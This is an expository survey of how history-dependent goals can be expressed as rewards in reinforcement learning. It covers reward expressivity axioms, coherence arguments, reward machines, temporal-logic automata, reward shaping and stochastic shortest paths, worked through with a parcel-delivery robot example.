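A reward with several numbers per step can express more goals than a reward with only one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that these vector rewards can characterize any set of deterministic policies. In the two-state example, one number could reward action 1 and another could reward action 2. If a policy has to reach a total of γ/(1 − γ²) on both, only the two policies that take different actions in the two states pass. Vector rewards don't help the parcel robot as long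 as its policy depends only on position.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares rewards with linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "eventually A". The logic can express a ranking of policies, based on the two-state example, that rewards on the latest transition cannot. But when both the policies and the environment are deterministic, a formula or a goal function, each of which judges the whole run, can sort policies into only two classes, so neither can rank three policies from best to worst.

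### When the latest transition is enough

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories and work out when a reward on the latest transition can represent them. They take four axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The designer can compare any two lotteries over histories (completeness), and the designer's preferences don't run in a circle (transitivity). Mixing a third lottery into both options in the same proportion doesn't change which is better (independence). If a lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is as good as it (continuity). When preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function u on histories such that the designer prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

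This is already enough for a reward that depends on the history. When transition t follows history h, let

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When u is the goal function g, this is the reward for a change in the verdict. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory might not be able to compute this reward.

A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, determines when the latest transition is enough. In terms of utility, it requires each transition t to have a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all continuations A and B,

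u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same transition before two continuations may shrink the difference between them, but it can't create a difference or reverse one. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they have a utility function of the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the empty history has utility 0. The reward r(t) then depends only on the transition.

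The parcel goal violates the fifth axiom. Let A be a walk from cell 1 to cell 4, and let B be a walk that starts in cell 1 and alternates between cells 1 and 2. Neither visits cell 0, so both have utility 0. Let t be a move from cell 0 to cell 1. With t in front, A is a delivery with utility 1, while B still has utility 0. The axiom requires 1 = γ(t) × 0, which no value of γ(t) satisfies.

Bowling and colleagues use the same framework to explain the examples of Abel and colleagues. The task of choosing different actions in two states violates the fifth axiom, because the value of an action depends on what the agent did in the other state. The example with the unreachable state conflicts with an assumption rather than an axiom, because preferences over histories can't distinguish policies that produce the same histories.

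Risk aversion can also require memory. Suppose a fair coin toss gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. A designer who subtracts c times the variance from the mean will prefer the second policy when c exceeds 2, but the agent must remember the toss to follow that policy.

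Some goals can't be expressed as a reward even with more memory. For example, an agent may have to maximize one expected total while keeping another above a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such tasks can violate the independence and continuity axioms, in which case no utility function over histories represents them.

### A discount factor that varies

The factor γ(t) in this theorem can differ from one transition to the next. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where a fixed discount factor fails. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four runs that include jumps. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and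 these four runs imply utilities of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one. Both values are wrong, and they reverse the order of the two paths. Pitis shows that no fixed γ below 1 avoids this reversal.

Pitis uses seven axioms to derive a discount factor that depends on the state and the action. It may exceed 1 at some steps as long as there is discounting in the long run, whereas Bowling and colleagues keep theirs between 0 and 1. Pitis also proves that a unique decision process with a fixed discount factor matches the utility of the optimal policy. A fixed factor can therefore still lead an agent to the best behaviour, but the values it produces may be wrong about how much worse the alternatives are.

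A variable discount factor lets a reward on positions express some history-based goals exactly. Suppose the robot earns 1 on entering cell 4 and 0 on every other move, and γ is 0 for a move into cell 0 or cell 4 and 1 for every other move. A factor of 0 removes all later rewards from the total, so a run from cell 2 totals 1 if the robot reaches cell 4 before cell 0 and 0 otherwise, which is the avoidance goal from the table. A reward on positions still cannot express the delivery goal, because the calculation for the fifth axiom ruled out every value of γ(t).

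Pitis's axioms apply only if preferences between future plans don't depend on how the agent reached its current state. If they do, he groups histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences between plans, and treats each group as a new state. This amounts to adding memory to the state.

### Utilities that fit any behaviour

Utilities over histories can express any goal function, but they are so general that any behaviour maximizes one of them. *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) makes this point in reply to coherence arguments, which hold that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility or else accept avoidable losses. For a deterministic policy π, let u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π would choose at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π always gets 1, the highest possible utility.

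The construction works equally well for a parcel robot that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 forever and for one that makes deliveries. So if all we know about a robot is that it maximizes some utility over histories, we can't predict its next move.

This problem also arises with rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The reward in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, which is 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others, makes any deterministic memoryless policy optimal if the designer lists only that policy's actions. Such a reward has no more predictive content than Shah's utility function until someone limits which rewards are plausible.

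In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace accepted that any behaviour fits some utility function but argued that agents still face pressure to become more goal-directed. An agent that cares about outcomes but has inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to make those preferences more consistent.

Steven Byrnes replied differently in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). He argued that coherence arguments apply to preferences about the state of the world in the distant future. An agent that also cares about what happens along the way may value the trip itself, so paying to travel in a circle need not be a mistake. Byrnes expected capable agents to have some preferences about future states, but he thought they could have other preferences too.

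Both replies add an assumption to the claim that a utility function exists, and assumptions like these let us begin to make predictions. Grace assumes the agent already has preferences about outcomes, and Byrnes restricts what the preferences are about.

### What competence at ordered goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) restrict the goals and assume that the agent is good at achieving them. A simple goal is to be in one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of n simple goals to achieve in order, where n is the depth, or a choice between several such sequences. Fetch-then-deliver has depth 2 because the agent must eventually reach cell 0 and then eventually reach cell 4.

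Competence means having a low failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible policy would achieve. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy with different goals can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

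√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The policy therefore contains a world model, in the sense that it determines approximate transition probabilities.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose we want to estimate the probability P that action a in state s leads to s′. The agent can take action a now and then try to get s′ at most k times in 50 trials, or take a different action b now and then try to get s′ more than k times. Its first action shows which bet it has chosen. As k rises from 0 to 50, a competent agent switches from the second bet to the first near the median number of successes, which is close to 50P. Each trial adds 2 to the depth and the first action adds 1, so 50 trials give a depth of 101.

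For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between about 0.425 and 0.575. With a failure rate of 0.9, the same bound requires a depth of 901. The bound is larger relative to P for rare transitions. For P = 0.01 and the original values of δ and n, it is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself.

The bound is loose when P = 0.5. The probability of at most 24 successes in 50 trials is about 0.444, and the probability of more than 24 is about 0.556. With δ = 0.1, the agent must choose a bet with a success probability of at least 0.9 × 0.556, or about 0.50, so at k = 24 it has to bet on more than 24 successes. At k = 25 the probabilities are reversed, so it has to bet on at most 25. The agent therefore switches at k = 25, and 25/50 gives the correct value of P.

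This result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also consider myopic agents, which are optimal for goals that they must achieve at the very next step. Such an agent's policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability, because if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal for the next step whatever the probabilities are.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents' training increased from 500 to 10,000 random steps, the mean error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 for goals built from 50 repetitions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error stayed low. These agents planned with an explicitly learned model. The experiment therefore shows that the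 method can recover a model from behaviour, but not whether agents built without an explicit model learn one.

The theorem avoids Shah's difficulty because the goals are known in advance and an external standard defines success. It applies only to environments the agent fully observes, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the world model to plan.

### Competence in some places only

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that an agent has one low failure rate for all goals. They prove that if a deterministic policy is not optimal, then for any failure rate δ below 1 there is a goal of some depth on which the policy exceeds δ. For example, an agent that achieves each subgoal with 99 per cent of the best possible probability falls below 90 per cent after 11 independent subgoals, because small shortfalls compound. The theorem of Richens and colleagues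 still stands, since it holds at a fixed depth, but we can't make the error arbitrarily small by increasing the depth while holding δ constant, at least for the policies that the proof covers.

The proof covers policies that choose an action using only the current state and the goal. Such a policy already fails at depth 2 on the row of cells, when the goal is "reach cell 0, then cell 4". The result is therefore less informative about agents that remember their progress.

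Lu and colleagues replace the single failure rate with a separate test for each transition. They construct goals whose best success probability depends only on that transition's probability P. If the agent passes the test with a failure rate δ below 0.5, the error in the recovered probability is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.037, or half the earlier bound. But the second term doesn't shrink with depth, so this bound never falls below about 0.031 in this example. Beyond a depth of about 530, the bound of Richens and colleagues is tighter.

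Unlike the earlier method, the test also requires the true transition probability or a good independent estimate of it. It is therefore more suitable for checking an agent in a simulator than for learning about an unknown environment. Lu and colleagues tried it in a maze with 625 cells. The agent found near-optimal routes to a key and a door when they placed these at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

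Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can be misleading, because if an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour is close to optimal. They keep the goals fixed and fit the environment model to the behaviour, whereas Shah fits a utility function to the behaviour.

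## Turning a history-based goal into a state-based reward

For the parcel robot, it is enough to add to the state whether the robot has been to cell 0. It is harder to see what to add for more complicated goals, but a standard procedure works for any goal that a finite automaton can recognize. The designer names the events that matter, writes the goal as a temporal logic formula or directly as an automaton, runs the automaton alongside the environment, and defines the reward on pairs of an environment state and an automaton state.

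A finite automaton has a fixed, finite set of states, including a starting state and some accepting states. After each event, it moves to a state that depends only on the event and its current state. Its verdict on a history is 1 if the history leaves it in an accepting state and 0 otherwise, so the automaton computes a goal function.

### Events and temporal operators

Two events matter in the parcel task, "cell 0" and "cell 4", each of which holds when the robot is in that cell. A labelling function maps each environment state to the events that hold in it, so cells 1, 2 and 3 get an empty label.

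Linear temporal logic combines events by means of "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to later steps. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, use a version for finite runs, which suits histories. It has four main operators:

- "Next A" is true at a step if the run has a further step and A is true there. On the run 2-3-4, "next cell 4" is false at the start and true after the first move.
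- "Eventually A" is true if A is true now or at some later step. "Eventually cell 4" is true at the start of both 2-3-4 and the six-step delivery.
- "Always A" is true if A is true now and at every later step. "Always not cell 0" is true at the start of 2-3-4 and false at the start of the delivery.
- "A until B" is true if B is true now or later and A is true at every step before that. "Not cell 4 until cell 0" is true at the start of the delivery, because the robot reaches cell 0 before it has been to cell 4. It is false for 2-3-4.

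"Until" is enough to define two of the others. "Eventually A" means "true until A", and "always A" means "not eventually not A".

The parcel goal is

eventually (cell 0 and eventually cell 4).

This formula describes what happens from the first state onward, but the designer tests it only on the history so far, as if the run had ended there. Once the robot has made the delivery, every longer history also satisfies the formula.

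For the momentary verdict, the history must also end in cell 4. Brafman and colleagues can write this as a pattern: any steps, then cell 0, then any steps, then cell 4, then the end. Their richer logic, LDLf, allows such patterns inside formulas and can express everything that the four operators can, and more. In one of their examples, a physician should alternate between checking a patient and updating the record, and upload the records occasionally, and always at the end. As a pattern, this is ((check; update)\*; upload)\*, where the star means any number of repetitions. The same rule takes five clauses with the four operators alone.

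A formula can mean something different on a finite run than on an endless one. For example, "always eventually cell 0" requires the robot to keep returning to cell 0 on an endless run, but only to finish there on a finite run, because "eventually cell 0" must still be true at the last step.

### From the formula to an automaton

One way to build the automaton is to work out, after each step, what the rest of the run must still satisfy. At the start, this is the whole parcel formula. A visit to any cell other than 0 leaves it unchanged. A visit to cell 0 reduces it to "eventually cell 4", and a later visit to cell 4 leaves nothing to satisfy. These three requirements become the automaton's three states: no parcel, parcel held and delivered.

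| Automaton state | Robot arrives in cell 0 | Robot arrives in cell 4 | Robot arrives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel | Parcel held | No parcel | No parcel |
| Parcel held | Parcel held | Delivered | Parcel held |
| Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |

"Delivered" is the only accepting state. For a goal this simple, a designer could just as well draw the automaton directly.

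### Pairs of position and memory

The product process runs the environment and the automaton together. Let δ(q, s′) be the automaton's next state when it is in state q and the robot arrives in s′. The transition probabilities between pairs are

P′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, s′), and 0 otherwise.

Five positions and three automaton states make 15 pairs, of which the robot can reach 13. It can't be in cell 0 before pickup or in cell 4 still holding the parcel, because it picks up and delivers on arrival. The reachable pairs are cells 1 to 4 before pickup, cells 0 to 3 with the parcel, and all five cells after delivery. If the episode ends on delivery, only cell 4 remains from the last group, which leaves nine pairs.

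The success reward now depends only on the latest transition. It is 1 for the transition from (3, parcel held) to (4, delivered) and 0 for every other transition, including the one from (3, no parcel) to (4, no parcel). A step-penalty reward is −1 for every transition that ends with the parcel undelivered and 0 for all others.

With the success reward and γ = 0.9, the Bellman optimality equation gives these values and best moves:

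| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel | unreachable | 0.66, left | 0.59, left | 0.53, left | 0.48, left |
| Parcel held | 0.73, right | 0.81, right | 0.90, right | 1.00, right | unreachable |

Cell 2 now has two entries, with different values and opposite moves. Before delivery, the robot has to choose a move in eight pairs, which gives 2⁸ = 256 deterministic memoryless policies. Four of these deliver the parcel from the start state. They differ only in cells 3 and 4 without the parcel, pairs the robot never reaches under these policies.

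Some deterministic memoryless policy on pairs does at least as well as every policy that uses the whole history. Grand-Clément's proof applies here because the probability of the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, and the reward depends only on the transition between pairs. The robot can follow such a policy in the original environment by updating the automaton's state after every move, since each history puts the automaton in exactly one state. The returns are the same in both processes, so a policy that is optimal on pairs is also optimal for the original goal.

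### Thirty years of translations

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove published an automatic translation of this kind in 1996, in *Rewarding Behaviors*. They label each state with a summary of the relevant history, and they find the labels by working backwards from the reward formula. For example, the formula might be "in cell 4 now, and in cell 0 at some time before". When the robot arrives in cell 4, the formula is true only if the robot had already been to cell 0 by the previous step, so the previous state needs a label that records whether it had. Working back another step adds no new condition to record, so one yes-or-no label is enough.

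Their example rewards the agent when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. With P and Q as the only facts, there are four basic states. In the two states where Q is false, the label only needs to record whether P was true one step ago. In the two where Q is true, it must also record whether P was true two steps ago, because that determines the current reward. The expanded process therefore has 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 states.

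A small expanded process is quicker to solve, but finding the smallest one can take a long time. Ten years later, Thiébaux and colleagues addressed this trade-off in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*. Their method creates an expanded state only when the search for a policy reaches it, so it spends no time on histories the search doesn't reach. They implemented this method and earlier ones in a planner called NMRDPP, which came second in the track for hand-coded knowledge at the First International Probabilistic Planning Competition. We can learn little about history-based rewards from that result, because they credit it to the advice they gave the planner about which actions to consider.

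Brafman and colleagues replaced the specialized logics of these earlier methods with standard ones, for which algorithms already existed. They built a separate automaton for each rewarded formula. If each automaton is as small as possible and the rewards stay separate, the combined automaton is as small as possible too. A designer can therefore add a goal without rebuilding the rest. But the numbers of states still multiply, so ten goals with three automaton states each can require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

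They also show how to reward a run only once, when it ends. The designer adds an action "stop" and a fact "done", which becomes true when the agent stops, and makes "done" a required condition in every formula. The agent then chooses when its run is evaluated.

### Reward machines and the reuse of experience

These translations were made for planning, where the transition probabilities are known. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines for agents that must learn by trial and error. A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a reward on each of its transitions. In the parcel machine, the transition from "parcel held" to "delivered" outputs 1 and all others output 0.

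The learning method builds on Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, the agent moves one entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. QRM, the version for reward machines, keeps one table for each machine state u and updates all of them after every step:

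q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α[r_u + γ maxₐ′ q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, r_u is the reward the machine would have output from state u, and u′ is the state it would have moved to. The agent can compute r_u and u′ because it has the machine.

Suppose all the estimates are 0, α is 0.5, and the robot goes straight to cell 4 without the parcel. It receives no reward, so ordinary Q-learning on pairs learns nothing from the run. QRM also updates the table for "parcel held", where the move from cell 3 to cell 4 would have earned 1, and raises that estimate to 0.5. If the robot repeats the run, the estimate for moving right from cell 2 with the parcel rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The robot therefore starts learning the second half of the delivery before it has picked up the parcel. Relabelling applies a similar idea to runs with different goal sets.

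The reuse is valid only if the parcel doesn't affect how the robot moves. If a heavy parcel made the wheels slip, a move without it would be a poor guide to the same move with it.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) tested QRM on a version of Office World, a 15-by-11 grid. In one task, the agent had to visit the left inner office, then the right one, and then return to its starting square, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. Another task was to visit three corners in a fixed order. After every 5,000 training steps, Krug and Neider ran the current policy 20 times for at most 500 steps each. They averaged the rewards from the last ten of these tests and divided by the highest possible reward.

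QRM reached the maximum score of 1 on both tasks. Q-learning on positions scored poorly, as expected, since position alone doesn't show which stage comes next. In a continuous version of the grid, a neural network that received the last 100 states also did poorly, although Krug and Neider expected 100 states to cover all the steps that mattered. Having the history in the input didn't ensure that the network learned to use it. The tests didn't include a learner that had the machine state but updated only one table, so they don't show how much QRM gained from its extra updates.

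### Machines learned from experience

QRM requires the designer to supply both a reward machine and a labelling function. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines need no labelling function because their transitions carry conditions on the raw state, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3".

An agent can also learn such a machine. It starts with a one-state machine and trains a policy with it. When the environment gives a reward that the machine didn't predict, the agent stores the run, uses a constraint solver to find the smallest machine that fits all the stored runs, and starts training again. In the grid version of Office World, this method also reached a score of 1. In continuous environments, it scored well but not optimally, as did the methods that were given the machine in advance.

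On the inner-office task, one of the learned machines had one fewer state than the true machine. Their rewards would differ only after the final stage, when the episode is already over, so no run could reveal the difference. A learned machine therefore describes the rewards on runs that can occur and may be wrong about others. The designer must also supply templates for the conditions. If the templates can't express the true conditions, Krug and Neider's convergence proof doesn't apply.

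Noisy rewards make this kind of learning harder, because no machine with fixed rewards can fit a sequence of events that earns 0.95 on one run and 1 on another. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025; extended from a 2022 conference paper) instead attaches a probability distribution over rewards to each transition. The learner accepts a machine if every observed reward lies within a known distance of the mean for its transition. The final machine only needs the correct means, because machines with equal means have the same optimal policies.

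One test of the method used a mining task in which the agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then a marketplace where prices vary. Over ten runs, the method found an optimal policy sooner than one that replayed each surprising run 20 times and averaged the rewards. A learner for machines with fixed rewards kept proposing larger machines to explain the noise and ran out of time. Without noise, the three methods did equally well. The method requires the designer to know a bound on the noise, and the noise must not hide the difference between two rewards with different means.

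### Machines from language and events from images

A robot with a camera has no labelling function unless someone provides one. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to write events and reward machines from task descriptions, and a vision-language model to detect the events in images. They generated ten machines for each of 12 tasks. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to an expert's version and the other six were malformed. When they gave the language model the expert's list of events, all 120 were equivalent.

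To train policies, however, Parac, Ardon and colleagues used the expert-written machines, so the success rates below measure event detection and learning, not the writing of machines. The agents learned from recorded runs. The comparison methods either imitated those runs or used a vision-language model to judge progress or success on the whole task.

| Task | Best method without a machine | Machine with detected events | Machine with true events |
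|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, green and blue triangle in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3D room: red, green and blue box in order | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Robot arm: put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Robot arm: close drawer and window, then lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

In the first three rows, detection errors barely lowered the success rate. The last task requires the model to recognize a closed drawer and a closed window, which it did least reliably. The success rate on that task was little more than half the rate with true events.

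Such errors can have lasting effects because an automaton doesn't recheck earlier detections. Suppose the parcel robot's detector wrongly reports "cell 0" on 2 per cent of steps. In 35 steps, the chance of at least one false report is about one half. A single false report moves the automaton to "parcel held". The robot then heads for cell 4 without a parcel, and the automaton counts a delivery.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues reduce the damage by keeping a probability for each machine state. Suppose the robot has no parcel and there is a 5 per cent chance that its next step takes it to cell 0. The detector reports 90 per cent of true arrivals and raises a false alarm 2 per cent of the time. After a report, the probability that the robot holds the parcel is

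0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70.

The reward for each step is the change in the expected total reward the machine has given so far. With a success reward, this is the change in the probability that the robot has achieved the goal, so it is the change reward for a graded verdict.

This method raised the success rate on the closing-and-locking task from 0.16 to 0.53. When Parac, Ardon and colleagues corrupted 2 per cent of the labels on the grid, an agent that trusted every label fell to 0.55 on an ordering task and 0.70 on an avoidance task, while the agent that used probabilities scored 0.79 and 0.85. The method needs an estimate of the detector's error rates, which requires some runs with correct labels.

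### Rewards that help an agent learn what to remember

Some agents have no machine state and must learn their own memory, usually in a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, studied which rewards help agents learn to remember. In one of their environments, an agent must cross a grid along an invisible path, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. To succeed reliably, it must remember which steps failed.

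Five networks with memory, each trained with ten random seeds, completed the path in 14 to 20 per cent of tests when the only reward was for success. An extra reward of 0.1 for each new step along the path raised this to between 26 and 75 per cent, depending on the network. A network without memory stayed at 5 per cent even with the extra reward. When the extra reward was for re-entering known squares instead, the networks with memory succeeded in only 2 to 7 per cent of tests.

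Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the frequency of rewards matters less than whether they depend on what the agent has to remember. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each reward for a known square was 1/128 the size of a reward for progress. But adding those small rewards produced worse results than adding none, which a shortage of reward can't explain.

By the same reasoning, a parcel robot with a learned memory would benefit from a reward for the pick-up. If this reward is a plain bonus, a robot that picks up the parcel but never delivers it keeps the bonus. Potential-based shaping, which Parac, Ardon and colleagues use with their machines, avoids this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

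Let Φ be 0.5 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The robot then receives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 for the pick-up and a penalty of 0.05 for each later step with the parcel. If it never delivers, the discounted penalties add up to 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.45, which cancels the bonus. If it does deliver, the discounted shaping terms also sum to zero, and the reward for success remains. The robot therefore gets a signal at the pick-up, the event it needs to remember, without any lasting gain from stopping halfway.

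### How large the memory can get

Three automaton states are enough for the parcel, but short formulas can require far more. *Rewarding Behaviors* gives the example of a reward whenever P was true exactly n steps ago. The agent must remember whether P was true at each of the last n steps, because each value determines a reward within the next n steps. That takes 2ⁿ labels, or more than a million for n = 20, and no translation can use fewer.

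In the worst case, Brafman and colleagues' construction is even larger. It first builds an automaton that may have several next states for the same event, and whose size can be exponential in the length of the formula. Converting this to an automaton with a single next state for each event can increase its size exponentially again. They report that most formulas lead to automata of manageable size, but a designer has to build the automaton for a particular goal to know whether this holds.

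To check that the robot has entered cell 4 exactly n times, the automaton needs a state for each number from 0 to n and one more for any higher count. It can't compare two counts that have no upper limit, such as the number of parcels collected and the number delivered, because it has only finitely many states.

Goals about a running total are a demanding case. In *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor consider an agent that wants to maximize the probability of collecting a total of at least V within T steps. A driver who has to catch a plane has such a goal, since arriving in time matters more than the average travel time.

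In their example, the first step gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a risky one that gives +1 or −2 with equal probability. It succeeds if the total is at least 0. Always playing safe succeeds with probability 0.5, and so does always taking the risk. If the agent plays safe after +1 and takes the risk after −1, it succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The environment state is the same after either first outcome, so the agent has to remember the total to do this.

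Adding the total to the state turns this into an ordinary decision process, with a reward of 1 at the end if the total is high enough. If the rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, the total can take up to 2TK + 1 values over T steps. With T = 100 and K = 1,000, that is up to 200,001 values for every environment state.

Xu and Mannor prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a much faster general method is unlikely. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items is worth at least V and weighs at most W. In the corresponding decision process, the agent takes or leaves each item in turn. Taking an item of weight w adds its value to the total, but the agent survives with probability only 2^(−w) and otherwise suffers a loss it can't make up. It therefore survives a selection of total weight T with probability 2^(−T). This means the agent can reach V with probability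 at least 2^(−W) exactly when a suitable selection exists, so a fast general method for the decision process would also solve the knapsack problem quickly.

### Goals about endless runs

The parcel automaton can confirm success after finitely many steps. For a goal such as "keep returning to cell 0 forever", every finite history could still lead to success or failure. An automaton for such a goal must accept or reject a run based on which states it visits infinitely often, so reaching an accepting state once does not confirm success.

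Learning from samples can be difficult when the agent has unlimited time to achieve its goal, even if a finite history can confirm success. Suppose a robot must enter one of two rooms, can't come out again, and has the goal of eventually opening a cupboard there. In one room, no attempt ever works. In the other, each attempt works with probability p, so with unlimited time the robot is guaranteed to succeed.

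If p is 1 in 100,000, there is about a 99 per cent chance that 1,000 practice attempts in each room will all fail, leaving the robot with no evidence about which room to choose. More practice would help for this value of p, but for any amount that the designer fixes in advance, some smaller p makes it insufficient. So no finite sample size can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every such environment.

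A deadline or a discount factor removes the difficulty by changing the goal. If the robot has only 100 attempts after it chooses a room, its probability of success in the right room is at most 100p, or 0.001, so choosing the wrong room lowers that probability by at most 0.001.

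## Negative reward until the goal, zero afterwards

If the robot receives −1 for every move up to and including the delivery and 0 afterwards, and the return is the undiscounted sum of these rewards, then a run that delivers on step T has a return of −T, the negative of the hitting time. A run that never delivers has a return of −∞. The return is at most 0, and it equals 0 only if the goal is already achieved at the start.

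When moves can fail, the hitting time varies from run to run, and the value of a policy is −E[T], minus the expected hitting time. Maximizing reward then means arriving soonest on average. If x stands for a pair of position and automaton state, the Bellman equation is

v(x) = −1 + maxₐ Σ P′(x, a, x′)v(x′)

before delivery, and v(x) = 0 after it. For the parcel task it gives these values:

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
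|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel | unreachable | −5 | −6 | −7 | −8 |
| Parcel held | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | unreachable |

The robot starts in cell 2 without the parcel, where the value is −6. When it passes through cell 2 again with the parcel, the value is −2. Every step of the delivery raises the value by 1 until it reaches 0.

*An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) uses this rise to explain why an optimal agent reaches the goal when rewards are undiscounted, 0 at the goal and negative everywhere else. The optimal value is finite at the start, rises on average by the size of the penalty at every step, and can't go above 0. This explanation relies on a fixed penalty. Suppose a robot starts 1 metre from its goal, halves the distance on every step and receives a penalty equal to its distance before each step.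 Its return is −1 − ½ − ¼ − … = −2, which is finite even though the robot never reaches the goal.

Errors in learned values can break the guarantee. Osinenko and colleagues test whether the agent's value estimate has risen by a set minimum since it last passed the test. If it has, the agent follows its learned policy. Otherwise, it relies increasingly on a policy known to reach the goal. The estimate can't exceed 0, so the agent can pass the test only a finite number of times. On six simulated control tasks, this agent learned faster than the standard algorithms and finished with equal or better returns, but it had a working policy to fall back on from the start.

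*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) also gives a negative reward for the action that reaches the goal, and ends the episode there. If that action has zero reward instead, as in the experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, every value in the table rises by 1, to −5 at the start and 0 in cell 3 with the parcel. A value of 0 then no longer means that the robot has finished. In the rest of this section, every action up to and including the one that reaches the goal has a negative reward unless stated otherwise.

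### Stochastic shortest paths

In an ordinary shortest-path problem, a traveller chooses a road at each junction and tries to reach a destination over the smallest total distance. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, studies the version in which each choice determines only the probabilities of the next junction, and the traveller tries to reach the destination at the lowest expected cost. With a cost of 1 per step, this is the step-penalty problem with the signs reversed.

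Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis credit the first formulation to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time. Eaton and Zadeh defined the state as the positions of both pursuer and target, which turned the moving target into a fixed destination. Later authors called the problem "first passage" or "transient programming".

A stationary policy is proper if, from every state, it reaches the destination with probability 1. In the parcel task, only one of the four deterministic policies that deliver the parcel from the robot's starting position is proper. Under the other three, a robot that starts in cell 4 without the parcel gets stuck, either pushing against the end of the row or stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 4.

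Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that the destination is absorbing and cost-free, that at least one policy is proper, and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost from some state. If the agent also has finitely many actions, they prove that:

- the Bellman equation has exactly one solution with value 0 at the destination, and this solution gives the optimal costs;
- value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each estimate with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, converges to that solution from any starting estimates that are 0 at the destination;
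- a stationary policy is optimal exactly when it takes a best action, according to the optimal costs, in every state, and at least one optimal policy is proper.

A step penalty satisfies the assumption about improper policies. From some state, an improper policy has a positive chance of never reaching the goal and being penalized by 1 at every step forever, so its expected total penalty is infinite. The designer still has to check that a proper policy exists. In a finite process, one exists if the agent has some chance of reaching the goal from every state, meaning there are no dead ends.

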